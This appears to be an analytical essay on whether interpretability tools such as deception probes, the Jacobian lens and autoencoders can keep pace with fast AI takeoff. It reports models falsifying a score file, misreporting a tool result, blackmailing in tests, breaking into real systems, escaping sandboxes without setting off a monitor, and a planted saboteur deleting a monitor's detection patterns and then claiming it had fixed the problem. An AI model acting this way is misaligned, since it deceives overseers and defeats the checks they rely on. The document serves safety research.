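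In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own answer, and tracing the influence of individual features supported this. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, although its behavior looks like deliberate deception, because the explanations referred to deception only at the point where it gave its answer.

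The researchers looked for this kind of independent support because further training did not make invented details rarer. They trusted general themes more than specifics, and gave more weight to claims that appeared several times in the text. The text also leaves things out, since the activations rebuilt from it captured only 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

In July 2026 Anthropic added the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words instead of a passage. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the calculation. A small change to an activation *h* in a middle layer spreads through the remaining layers. It alters the final activations *h*′, from which the model chooses its words, both at that point and later in the text. The lens averages this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

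*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

word scores = *W* · norm(*J h*)

Here "norm" rescales the result, and *W* is the model's table for turning a final activation into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model output at some point. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from how the model uses the activation in any one text.

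Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this tool to study Sonnet 4.5 again. In one scenario, the model reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail. When the researchers switched off these patterns and similar ones, it sometimes did. This supports the earlier study with a different method, since the lens finds directions from the words they lead to rather than from pairs of prompts. However, it has the same weakness, because removing the model's suspicion might also remove its caution.

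The lens also helped with a case from the Opus 4.6 audit. The model was told to improve a system's performance, but it typed better numbers into the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered them.

The first version of the lens covered only concepts that fit into a single token, usually a short word or part of one, and its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had an improved version, the J++ lens. They had found that some positions in a text add a lot of noise to the average, so their version groups similar activations, calculates a separate *J* for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the groups giving poor readings. It also filters out spurious words and incorporates the R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. In their tests, it showed the hidden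 steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either older lens.

That took about three months, the time assumed earlier for one round of repair. Other researchers were also checking the original lens. The commentaries Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include an independent replication of some of its findings on an open-weight model. But the J++ tests measured how well the lens reads a model's reasoning, not how well it catches misbehaviour. Researchers may have to wait for the next troublesome model to find out whether it is better at that too.

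### What internals can add after a real incident

By 2026 models were causing trouble outside artificial scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

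Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but missed some transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran an automatic scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out and found no other cases as severe. Interpretability tools would be a poor substitute for this kind of search. Applying a natural language autoencoder to 50 points in each of the 481 million transcripts would produce about 24 billion passages of text, many with invented details.

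White-box evidence is more useful for working out why a model acted as it did. A transcript shows that Claude attacked a real system after being told the system was simulated, but it may not show whether Claude believed what it was told. It would be much more worrying if Claude had noticed that the system was real and carried on anyway than if it had been mistaken. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is hard to identify from a model's written reasoning alone, because the same sentence could be an honest mistake or an excuse.

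The Opus 4.6 audit gives a general idea of what examining a model's internals can contribute. In the rigged-tool case, the internals made the model look less deceptive than its answer did, and in the falsified-scores case they confirmed a bad impression. Researchers could also replay an incident while suppressing the model's representation of being in a test, to see whether the model would still attack a system it thought was real. The result would be suggestive at best, because the confounder from the Sonnet 4.5 study would apply here too.

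Milder incidents may provide better practice because they do little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassing restrictions on data access. The known cases had minimal effects. Anthropic plans to report such behaviour more often, without waiting for the next model's system card. This would help outside researchers base tests on what models actually do.

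### Where the cycle breaks

Models have continued to get better at recognising tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5's tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In reasoning quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that the model often said it recognised the scenarios. Anthropic therefore expected it to recognise them without saying so too, and did not trust its behaviour to be representative. The problem remained in late 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an AISI test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, researchers have very few runs where the model doesn't suspect a test to compare with the rest.

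More realistic tests help keep models from recognising that they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite eleven evaluations so that the prompts looked more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise. When AISI ran real deployment tasks through its own testing software, models could not reliably tell them from the originals, but they still found safety scenarios generated by the software somewhat recognisable. AISI found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, including Sonnet 4.5, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. Real tasks look like the best basis for tests, but they rarely give a model the chance to do something disastrous. Researchers still have to invent that chance, which is the most important part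 of the test.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check on the tools. It matters for monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

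One such property is that models have needed to write out difficult reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press article on AISI's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

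AISI also asked models to break out of sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs there. The monitor still caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions.

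Silent reasoning makes white-box methods more valuable, because the reasoning still has to happen somewhere in the network. The Jacobian lens can already follow simple cases. When Anthropic asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Claude could also partly control what the lens picked up. Telling it not to think about a concept made the concept appear less strongly than telling it to, but much more strongly than not mentioning it at all. A monitor could exploit this incomplete suppression for now, though more capable models may suppress concepts better. Following the reasoning on a 40-minute problem would also be much harder than following two steps of arithmetic.

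Developers can also remove a symptom without fixing its cause. Suppose a model misbehaves in artificial scenarios, and its developer trains it on similar ones until it stops. The model may have learned to behave better, or only to recognise the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done some of both. Anthropic repeated its steering study on a version from earlier in training, which voiced less suspicion that it was being tested and misbehaved slightly more often. With test awareness suppressed, this version misbehaved considerably more than the finished model did under the same suppression, and sometimes more than Sonnet 4. So the later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests, even though test recognition also grew.

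The best remedy, where possible, is to find and fix the cause. In the case of the Russian replies, a developer could correct the faulty training examples. Training the model to answer in English might have hidden the fault without correcting the model's mistaken guesses about users. Where the cause is unclear, researchers can at least check whether an improvement persists when they suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

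Anthropic has also tried to change what a model thinks without directly training what it does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even without an interruption, and switching off the patterns this training had added mostly undid the improvement. This suggests the training changed something that drives behaviour. The training also changed what the lens shows, so if developers start training models until the lens shows reassuring words, it will no longer provide independent evidence.

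A correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier system cards had described both of the alignment problems it blamed for the break-ins. But a developer can know that a model has a tendency without knowing where it will cause trouble, and these incidents also required a configuration mistake. The problem extends beyond one company. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most advanced systems.

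AISI responded more decisively after an incident of its own. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Acting on the warning took about two months, which is most of a three-month round, but a takeoff lasting years leaves time for several such pauses.

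## Fast takeoff: tools that must work on models nobody has studied

A four-month takeoff leaves time for about one round of repair, so a tool that researchers had tested only on weaker models would have to produce reliable results the first time they used it on a much stronger one.

Small risks add up under these conditions. Suppose takeoff runs through ten models, and each new one has a 10% chance of breaking a deception probe without anyone noticing. The chance that the probe still works on the tenth model is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If researchers could find and repair each failure before the next model arrived, the chance would stay near 90% for each model. Without repairs, the risk per model would have to be only about 1% for the probe to have a 90% chance of working on the tenth.

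Developers also have to trust the tool. A developer in a hurry is unlikely to withdraw its best model because of a reading that nobody can check, so researchers need to gather evidence in advance that the tool will be reliable.

### Four ways a tool can fail on a stronger model

Scale is the most obvious problem. A probe trained on one model doesn't fit another with longer activation vectors, so researchers have to retrain or translate it. A retrained probe may still fail if the stronger model's lies are subtler than those in the training examples, which came from weaker models.

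A stronger model may also use concepts that people lack. Researchers can only label examples of things they recognise, and a natural language autoencoder has to describe activations in existing words. These limits may matter less if the dangerous part of a plan involves familiar concepts. For example, a model that invents an escape plan people can't understand presumably still represents its developers and whether they would approve of the plan.

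A third possibility is a change in how models work. Current models do much of their hard reasoning in text, but a developer could let them pass vectors from one step to the next instead. Probes could still read the vectors, but researchers would lose the written reasoning they now use to check the probes. A completely new architecture might not have the kind of layers and activations the tools were built for.

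A model may also learn to deceive in ways a probe misses if developers penalise it whenever the probe detects deception. A very capable model might even work out how people are monitoring it and deliberately suppress the patterns they look for. Tests on cooperative models provide little evidence about either problem, because both appear only once a model has a reason to hide something.

Researchers can study scale fairly well with the models they already have. They can only simulate the other problems, so most of the evidence on transfer is about new settings and larger models.

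### Deception probes in unfamiliar settings

The usual score in these tests is the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders produce probes that transfer better. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in 4,046 requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Some were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but only asked the model to do something innocent with the text, such as count its words. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training.

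An ordinary linear probe scored a perfect 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on new ones. Probes restricted to about 20 autoencoder features also did well on familiar requests, but clearly worse on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn quirks of the training data.

The trouble arose partly because the autoencoder lost information. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, instead of the original activations, lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones. The autoencoder was still useful for finding mistakes in the data. One feature responded to question marks, and it separated harmful from harmless requests because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final probes, so the ordinary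 probe's excellent score is partly due to the autoencoder.

Sam Marks, who studies model auditing at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might fail this test because an algorithm chose which features to use. The point of understandable features is that a person can reject those that look like accidents, so Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose features by their meaning.

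In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it in three other settings. The probe scored 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm its account of an insider trade, 0.706 on the model's original report of the trade, and only 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

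They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. A language model described each direction from examples and judged how likely it was to apply in other settings. Using only the 19 best-rated directions raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. When the researchers instead selected directions using labelled examples from the new setting, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The model's activations contained useful information about sandbagging, but knowing what each direction meant wasn't enough to find it. In a fast takeoff, researchers would have few or no labelled examples from the new setting.

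Training probes on more varied data can make them much more reliable on unfamiliar text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on clean data for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, but the scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the score to about 0.98, even on styles the probe had never seen. It also showed that an apparent decline in probe performance on larger models came from narrow training data, not scale.

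Unfortunately, deception varies in kind as well as style. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) finds that aiming probes at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, improves detection by 20% on average across ten scenarios. The instructions used to produce a probe's training data explain 70% of its performance, far more than any other factor. Aiming a probe at one kind of deception is a practical way to improve it when researchers know what kind to expect. But in 8 of 16 cases, the probe designed for a given kind of deception was not among the three best at detecting it. Nobody knows how well these probes work on AI agents that plan and use tools over many steps.

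Training a whole model to detect lies has run into the same difficulty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. To establish that a model was lying, they asked it a question neutrally, then put it under pressure and checked whether it contradicted its first answer. They trained Gemma 3 models on half the kinds of lies and tested them on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new ones, and more training did not close the gap.

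How well the detectors transferred depended on how similar the tasks looked. Training on cases where a model denied being able to make pictures out of text helped detect deliberate mistakes at chess, since both involve a false claim of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned the features of each kind of lie more than features common to all lies.

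Asking a very large model whether a response was a lie worked much better. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99 without special training, while small models performed near chance. Lie detection may therefore improve with scale, but only if the judging model answers honestly.

### Moving tools from small models to large ones

If models represent similar things in similar ways, researchers may be able to translate a tool instead of rebuilding it. They run the same text through a small and a large model and fit a map between the activations:

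*h*(large) ≈ *W h*(small) + *b*

A steering vector *v* is a difference between two activations, so the map's constant *b* cancels and the translated vector is *Wv*. Researchers can then rescale it and adjust its strength. Fitting the map requires access to the large model but no labelled examples of bad behaviour, which would be a big advantage if a new model arrived every two weeks.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses this approach to move vectors that change the language a model responds in from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The transferred vectors worked almost as well as the large model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few cases in between. This is a problem for safety because researchers could not tell from a good average whether the one vector they needed still worked.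 *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a similar method for steering a large model with vectors found in a smaller, related model.

*VERS* (2026) takes the idea much further. It identifies a direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that makes the model express less doubt and reason more briefly. The translated direction had the same effect in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, nearly 140 times as many. Its strength had to be tuned separately for each model.

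They also tried to carry over the natural language autoencoder they had trained on the small model. With fitted maps, it could produce explanations for models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, but these contained little information specific to the larger models. This is a serious limitation because researchers read a stronger model largely to find out what is new in it. A translated steering vector can control a behaviour they already know about, but a map from the small model's activations can't supply a representation that the small model lacks.

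The Qwen3 models share a design and a tokenizer. *Rift* (2026) tests transfer between different model families. It describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 shared reference texts, which gives 48 numbers that researchers can compare across models. A deception probe built on Qwen this way also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. It worked across languages too, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the prompts for lies.

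So something about deception seems to be common to different models, which is the best news here for a fast takeoff. However, being told to lie gives a model no incentive to disguise its activations, and all of these models process text in broadly similar ways. The result is therefore reassuring about differences in scale and somewhat reassuring about modest changes in design, but it provides almost no evidence about models that conceal their deception.

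Larger models might also be easier to train with a lie detector's help. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a training method in which a detector flags suspicious responses for careful reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But that comparison uses a detector that catches 99% of lies, and it's unclear whether a detector would catch as many on an unfamiliar model.

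### Rehearsing on model organisms

Researchers can also practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. They give one of these models to auditors who don't know what the flaw is and see whether they can find it. This lets researchers rehearse for behaviour that hasn't yet appeared naturally, and they can check the auditors' findings because they know which flaw was planted.

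In the best-known exercise, from March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked other researchers to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped extract the objective, in one of the more impressive demonstrations of the technique. But the auditors also had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents came from the training that had planted the objective. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that some of the solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious documents. Marks later acknowledged that searching the documents by meaning, with no access to the model's internals, was a good alternative. The exercise shows the value of access to training data at least as clearly as the value of interpretability, and a naturally occurring flaw might not leave such obvious evidence in the data.

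A second test was closer to a real audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An AI agent ran about 2,100 test conversations on the models. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and identify the saboteurs.

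The auditor classified all five models correctly. It estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and a less than 50% chance for each benign model. Some of the sabotage was blatant. When one model had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception, then reported that the problem was fixed.

On its own, though, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always identified sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This suggests that two hours of expert attention can be enough when the evidence is plain. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and they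 sometimes stated their intentions in their private reasoning. The audit also relied on behaviour and written text, so it provides little evidence about white-box tools.

How much confidence should a run of successes give? If a tool misses a fraction *m* of flawed models, the chance that it catches *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the successes leave reasonably plausible:

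*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Flawed models caught without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Catching three saboteurs out of three is therefore weak evidence that a method would catch a fourth. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. Even a perfect score on it would leave a miss rate of 5% plausible. That estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes the dangerous model resembles a random draw from the collection.

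### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws are easier to find for several reasons. Their makers usually add them in a short burst of extra training, which may leave a more distinct trace than a tendency that develops gradually. The auditors know that some of the models have flaws. The makers also have to confirm that the training worked, so they may favour flaws that show up in some test. Treutlein and colleagues suspected that one of their techniques, writing the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue, might succeed only because of how they had trained the saboteur models.

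On the other hand, researchers can train a model organism to conceal its flaw, while many natural flaws are easy to see. Planted flaws are also useful for comparing tools. If one method finds a hidden objective and another doesn't, the first is probably more likely to find natural flaws too, though the comparison doesn't show how often either method would find them.

Results on natural flaws are less reassuring. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and concluded that other similar behaviour might remain undetected. Even deciding what counts as a natural lie is hard. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check, so some of the apparent detector errors in any such test are labelling errors.

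Failure on a planted flaw is therefore strong evidence against a tool, while success is only moderate evidence for it. In a slow takeoff, researchers can follow up a success by testing the tool on natural flaws in stronger models, but in a fast takeoff, success on planted flaws may be most of the evidence they get.

Researchers could make the rehearsals harder. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests imitating a model too clever for people to understand by forbidding researchers to look at a current model's outputs. They could only show those outputs to a weaker model and work from its reports. Researchers could also build a tool on one generation of models, freeze its settings, and run it once on the next generation. The result of that first run is the best available estimate of how the tool would do in a fast takeoff, and researchers can only get it before they start tuning the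 tool on the new models.

### How much certainty a fast takeoff requires

In 2022 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, ordered the goals of transparency research roughly by difficulty. The easiest are best-case goals, where the tools reveal some true and useful things about a model. Worst-case goals are harder because the tools must be able to rule something out, such as a dangerous plan anywhere in the network. The task also gets harder when researchers go from inspecting a finished model to understanding how training gives it its traits, and harder again if the tools must stay reliable when developers train the model against them. Worst-case goals are most difficult for deceptive models, which may be trying to defeat the tools.

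Existing successes are near the bottom of this ladder. The Sonnet 4.5 study, for instance, showed that the model's recognition of tests affected its behaviour, but it didn't rule out other problems.

Best-case interpretability tools can be enough in a slow takeoff. A tool might detect a dangerous tendency only a third of the time. If researchers have time to examine six weakly dangerous models, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. If they have time to examine only one, the chance is 33%. In a fast takeoff, developers need something much closer to worst-case inspection of a deceptive model. If they plan to train away whatever the tool detects, the tool must also keep working after that training.

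Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that current approaches will reliably detect deception. Tools such as sparse autoencoders miss things, and researchers can't tell how much because they have no complete account of a model to compare against. Models also seem to contain a few clear mechanisms alongside many messy rules of thumb, any of which might matter. Failing to find a deceptive mechanism would prove little, although finding one would be strong evidence of danger. Nanda thinks black-box methods have equally deep problems, so these limits aren't a reason to abandon white-box ones.

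The table above partly supports this argument. To show that a tool misses no more than one dangerous model in a thousand, researchers would need it to catch about 3,000 realistic examples in a row. Nobody has nearly that many, and concealment could still make the dangerous model different from all of them. Ambitious interpretability aims for a full understanding of how networks compute, which could in principle provide confidence without so many trials, but that understanding is still far away.

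Nanda instead suggests treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Suppose a probe and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning each miss 20% of dangerous actions. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same actions. A probe that needs little compute can also flag conversations for a more intensive check.

This is a sensible plan at any takeoff speed, but it is weaker in a fast takeoff because one change in a model could damage several layers of defense at once. If a model switched to reasoning in vectors, a text monitor would be useless and researchers would lose the evidence they used to check their probes. Researchers could discover which layers fail together during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to guess, and the 4% figure could be far too optimistic.

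### Will the dangerous models be a different kind of thing?

Nate Soares, a longtime researcher of AI risk, argued in 2022 that AI development is likely to include a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to carry over to many new kinds of problem but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He reasoned that general competence tends to spread because the world corrects mistaken beliefs and bad plans in every field, but nothing comparable corrects mistaken aims. Human evolution is the standard analogy. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but the intelligence it produced let people invent contraception.

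If Soares is right, researchers would do most of their testing before the turn, on systems that hadn't yet become dangerous in the relevant way. Every tool could pass those tests, and several safeguards might then fail together after the turn. A slow takeoff wouldn't necessarily help if the turn itself were sudden.

However, the argument casts more direct doubt on good behaviour than on interpretability. A deception probe can work on a dishonest model, but only if the model keeps representing deception in a form the probe can recognise. By Soares's reasoning, a more competent system should have a more accurate picture of the world, including of when it is misleading someone. The transfer of deception probes between model families is consistent with this. But the representation could move or split into several more refined concepts, and a system with bad aims would have a reason to hide it.

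Critics also question whether the turn would be so abrupt. The abilities of recent models have spread across many tasks over several generations, which has given researchers a series of imperfect systems to study. That record is some evidence for continuity so far, but it is weak evidence about a period when AI systems do most of the research and developers may adopt new designs quickly.

Leo Gao, a researcher known for work on sparse autoencoders, thought it quite likely that a paradigm change would come between current AI and AGI, and imagined AGI arriving in perhaps ten years. Tools built for today's models might then not work at all on the dangerous ones. Gao still saw value in interpretability research, because understanding today's models would help people notice which assumptions no longer held.

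Gao gave the hypothetical example of discovering that current models work, in effect, by looking up similar cases and combining them. That would help explain why current alignment methods succeed. If researchers later examined an AGI's internals and found something far more entangled, they would have good reason to expect those methods to fail. In a slow takeoff, developers could respond to this warning by stopping to build new tools. In a fast one, the warning helps only if they are willing to stop without knowing how long the new tools will take.

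*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, because there won't be much time for a replacement to emerge. It recommends that anyone who expects a paradigm change study problems that have stayed relevant across several architectures, such as how networks pack many concepts into the same units.

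That reply is convincing for short timelines, but less so for a fast takeoff. If AI researchers can do ten years of work in one, a paradigm change that Gao expected to take a decade could happen during takeoff. Later dangerous models might then look unfamiliar even if the first one doesn't. Tools for language models could still be valuable for controlling the earliest systems, because those systems would design their successors.

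### Whether to wait for better models to study

Some problems are hard to study because no current model has them in a realistic form. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to leave most such problems until models improve. Its example is detecting deception in models that reason in vectors. The team considers this extremely important but doubts that work on it now would be productive, because it is so unsure what those models will look like. It also thinks researchers could reasonably put off work on lie detection until they have better natural examples of lying.

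There is a good case for this advice, because researchers who guess wrong about a future design may spend a year on a tool for a model that nobody builds, when they could have worked on something that exists. But the advice assumes there will be time to do the work later, and in a fast takeoff there might not be.

The trade-off depends on two quantities. Let *k* be how many times as much a month of work would achieve later, and *p* the chance that takeoff leaves time for it. Waiting is better when

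*p* × *k* > 1

If work on a problem would be ten times as productive later, waiting makes sense when the chance of a usable window is above 10%. If it would be only 1.5 times as productive, that chance has to be above 67%. A researcher could therefore sensibly postpone one problem and start on another, whatever their view of takeoff speed.

Lie detection looks like a poor candidate for waiting. Current examples are flawed, but work with them has already shown that probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another and that varied training data helps. Researchers can use both lessons now. Vector reasoning is a better candidate, because *k* could be very large if today's guesses about it are wrong. Some preparation would still be useful whatever the details turn out to be. Researchers could practise checking a probe without written reasoning by hiding that reasoning from themselves until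 the test is over. If a developer then adopted vector reasoning during a fast takeoff, researchers would at least know how often their checks went wrong without the text.

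## AI systems as interpretability researchers during takeoff

A four-month takeoff would leave people very little time, but AI systems could still do a lot of research in it. Takeoff is fast largely because AI systems do the work of improving AI, and those systems could also study models. If they did as much interpretability research in a month as people now do in a year, they would do four years' worth in four months.

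In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that could run during takeoff: better AI speeds up capability research, and AI that people can safely use speeds up safety research. His worst scenarios are those in which capability research accelerates while safety research still depends on people, who are slower and scarcer than AI researchers. Even if AI can do safety research, a developer in a race may keep nearly all its AI researchers on capability work, and Carlsmith considers this underinvestment an extremely serious way for automated alignment research to fail.

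Some forecasters expect most alignment research to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, disputes the underlying assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. Whether interpretability research speeds up depends on which parts of the work AI can do.

### Which steps AI can do

An interpretability researcher forms a hypothesis about what some part of a model does, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, and judges whether the results support it. AI has done narrow versions of this for years. A language model can read passages that activate a feature and propose a label, and Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* lists labelling neurons among the jobs AI already does. A person spending ten minutes per feature would need about 11 working years to label a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features.

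*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* calls this "pipeline automation", because people design the process and AI carries it out. Its author was much more sceptical about "research automation", in which AI also comes up with the ideas. In 2026, several groups tested agents on tasks closer to the whole research process.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on the components of six circuits that human researchers had already explained in published work. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to test them and revised them based on the results, using about 14 tool calls. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but letting it choose its own experiments added little, because a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote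 its explanation in one pass also matched them fairly well.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on a harder task. Each agent received a concept, such as text written in Portuguese, and searched the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder for the one that best represented it. A good feature should respond to Portuguese but not to English text about Portuguese, and adding it to the model's activations should make the model write Portuguese.

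| Measure | Best agent | Features chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model's output | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents came close to the experts at finding features that correlate with a concept, but not at finding features that strongly affect the model's behavior. They could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but they often misread the measurements. So they were weakest at judging evidence, even on a task where each answer was a single feature. The agent in the sabotage audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with the same step.

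White-box tools don't necessarily help agents much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gain.

### The step that sets the pace

If AI speeds up only some steps, the others soon take up most of the time. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI takes over and *s* how many times faster it does that share. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *p* for the part people still do and *p*/*s* for the rest, so

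speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can run. If AI does 80% of the work 50 times faster, the project runs about 4.6 times faster. If it does 70% at that speed, the project runs about 3.2 times faster, and even infinitely fast agents would raise that to only 3.3.

If capability research runs four times faster than today, interpretability keeps pace at 80% but falls behind at 70%, with a break-even point of about 77%. The table shows the effect on rounds of practice, assuming that a round takes 90 days without automation and that time horizons, which doubled every 3.6 months in late 2026, double four times as fast.

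| Share automated | Speed-up | Length of a round | Full rounds in four months | Growth in models' time horizon during a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90 days | 1 | 10-fold |
| 70% | 3.2 | 28 days | 4 | 2.1-fold |
| 80% | 4.6 | 19 days | 6 | 1.6-fold |
| 95% | 14.5 | 6 days | 19 | 1.2-fold |

At the pace of late 2026, the horizon grew 1.8-fold during a round. Automating 70% of interpretability would therefore leave researchers slightly worse off than they were then, because the model would change slightly more by the time they had repaired each tool. Without any automation, the horizon would grow tenfold during a round.

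Capability research has slow steps too. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of AI forecasts, points out that a complex process can go only as fast as its slowest step allows. But capability researchers can often judge a result by whether a benchmark score went up, whereas interpretability researchers have to decide whether an explanation is true.

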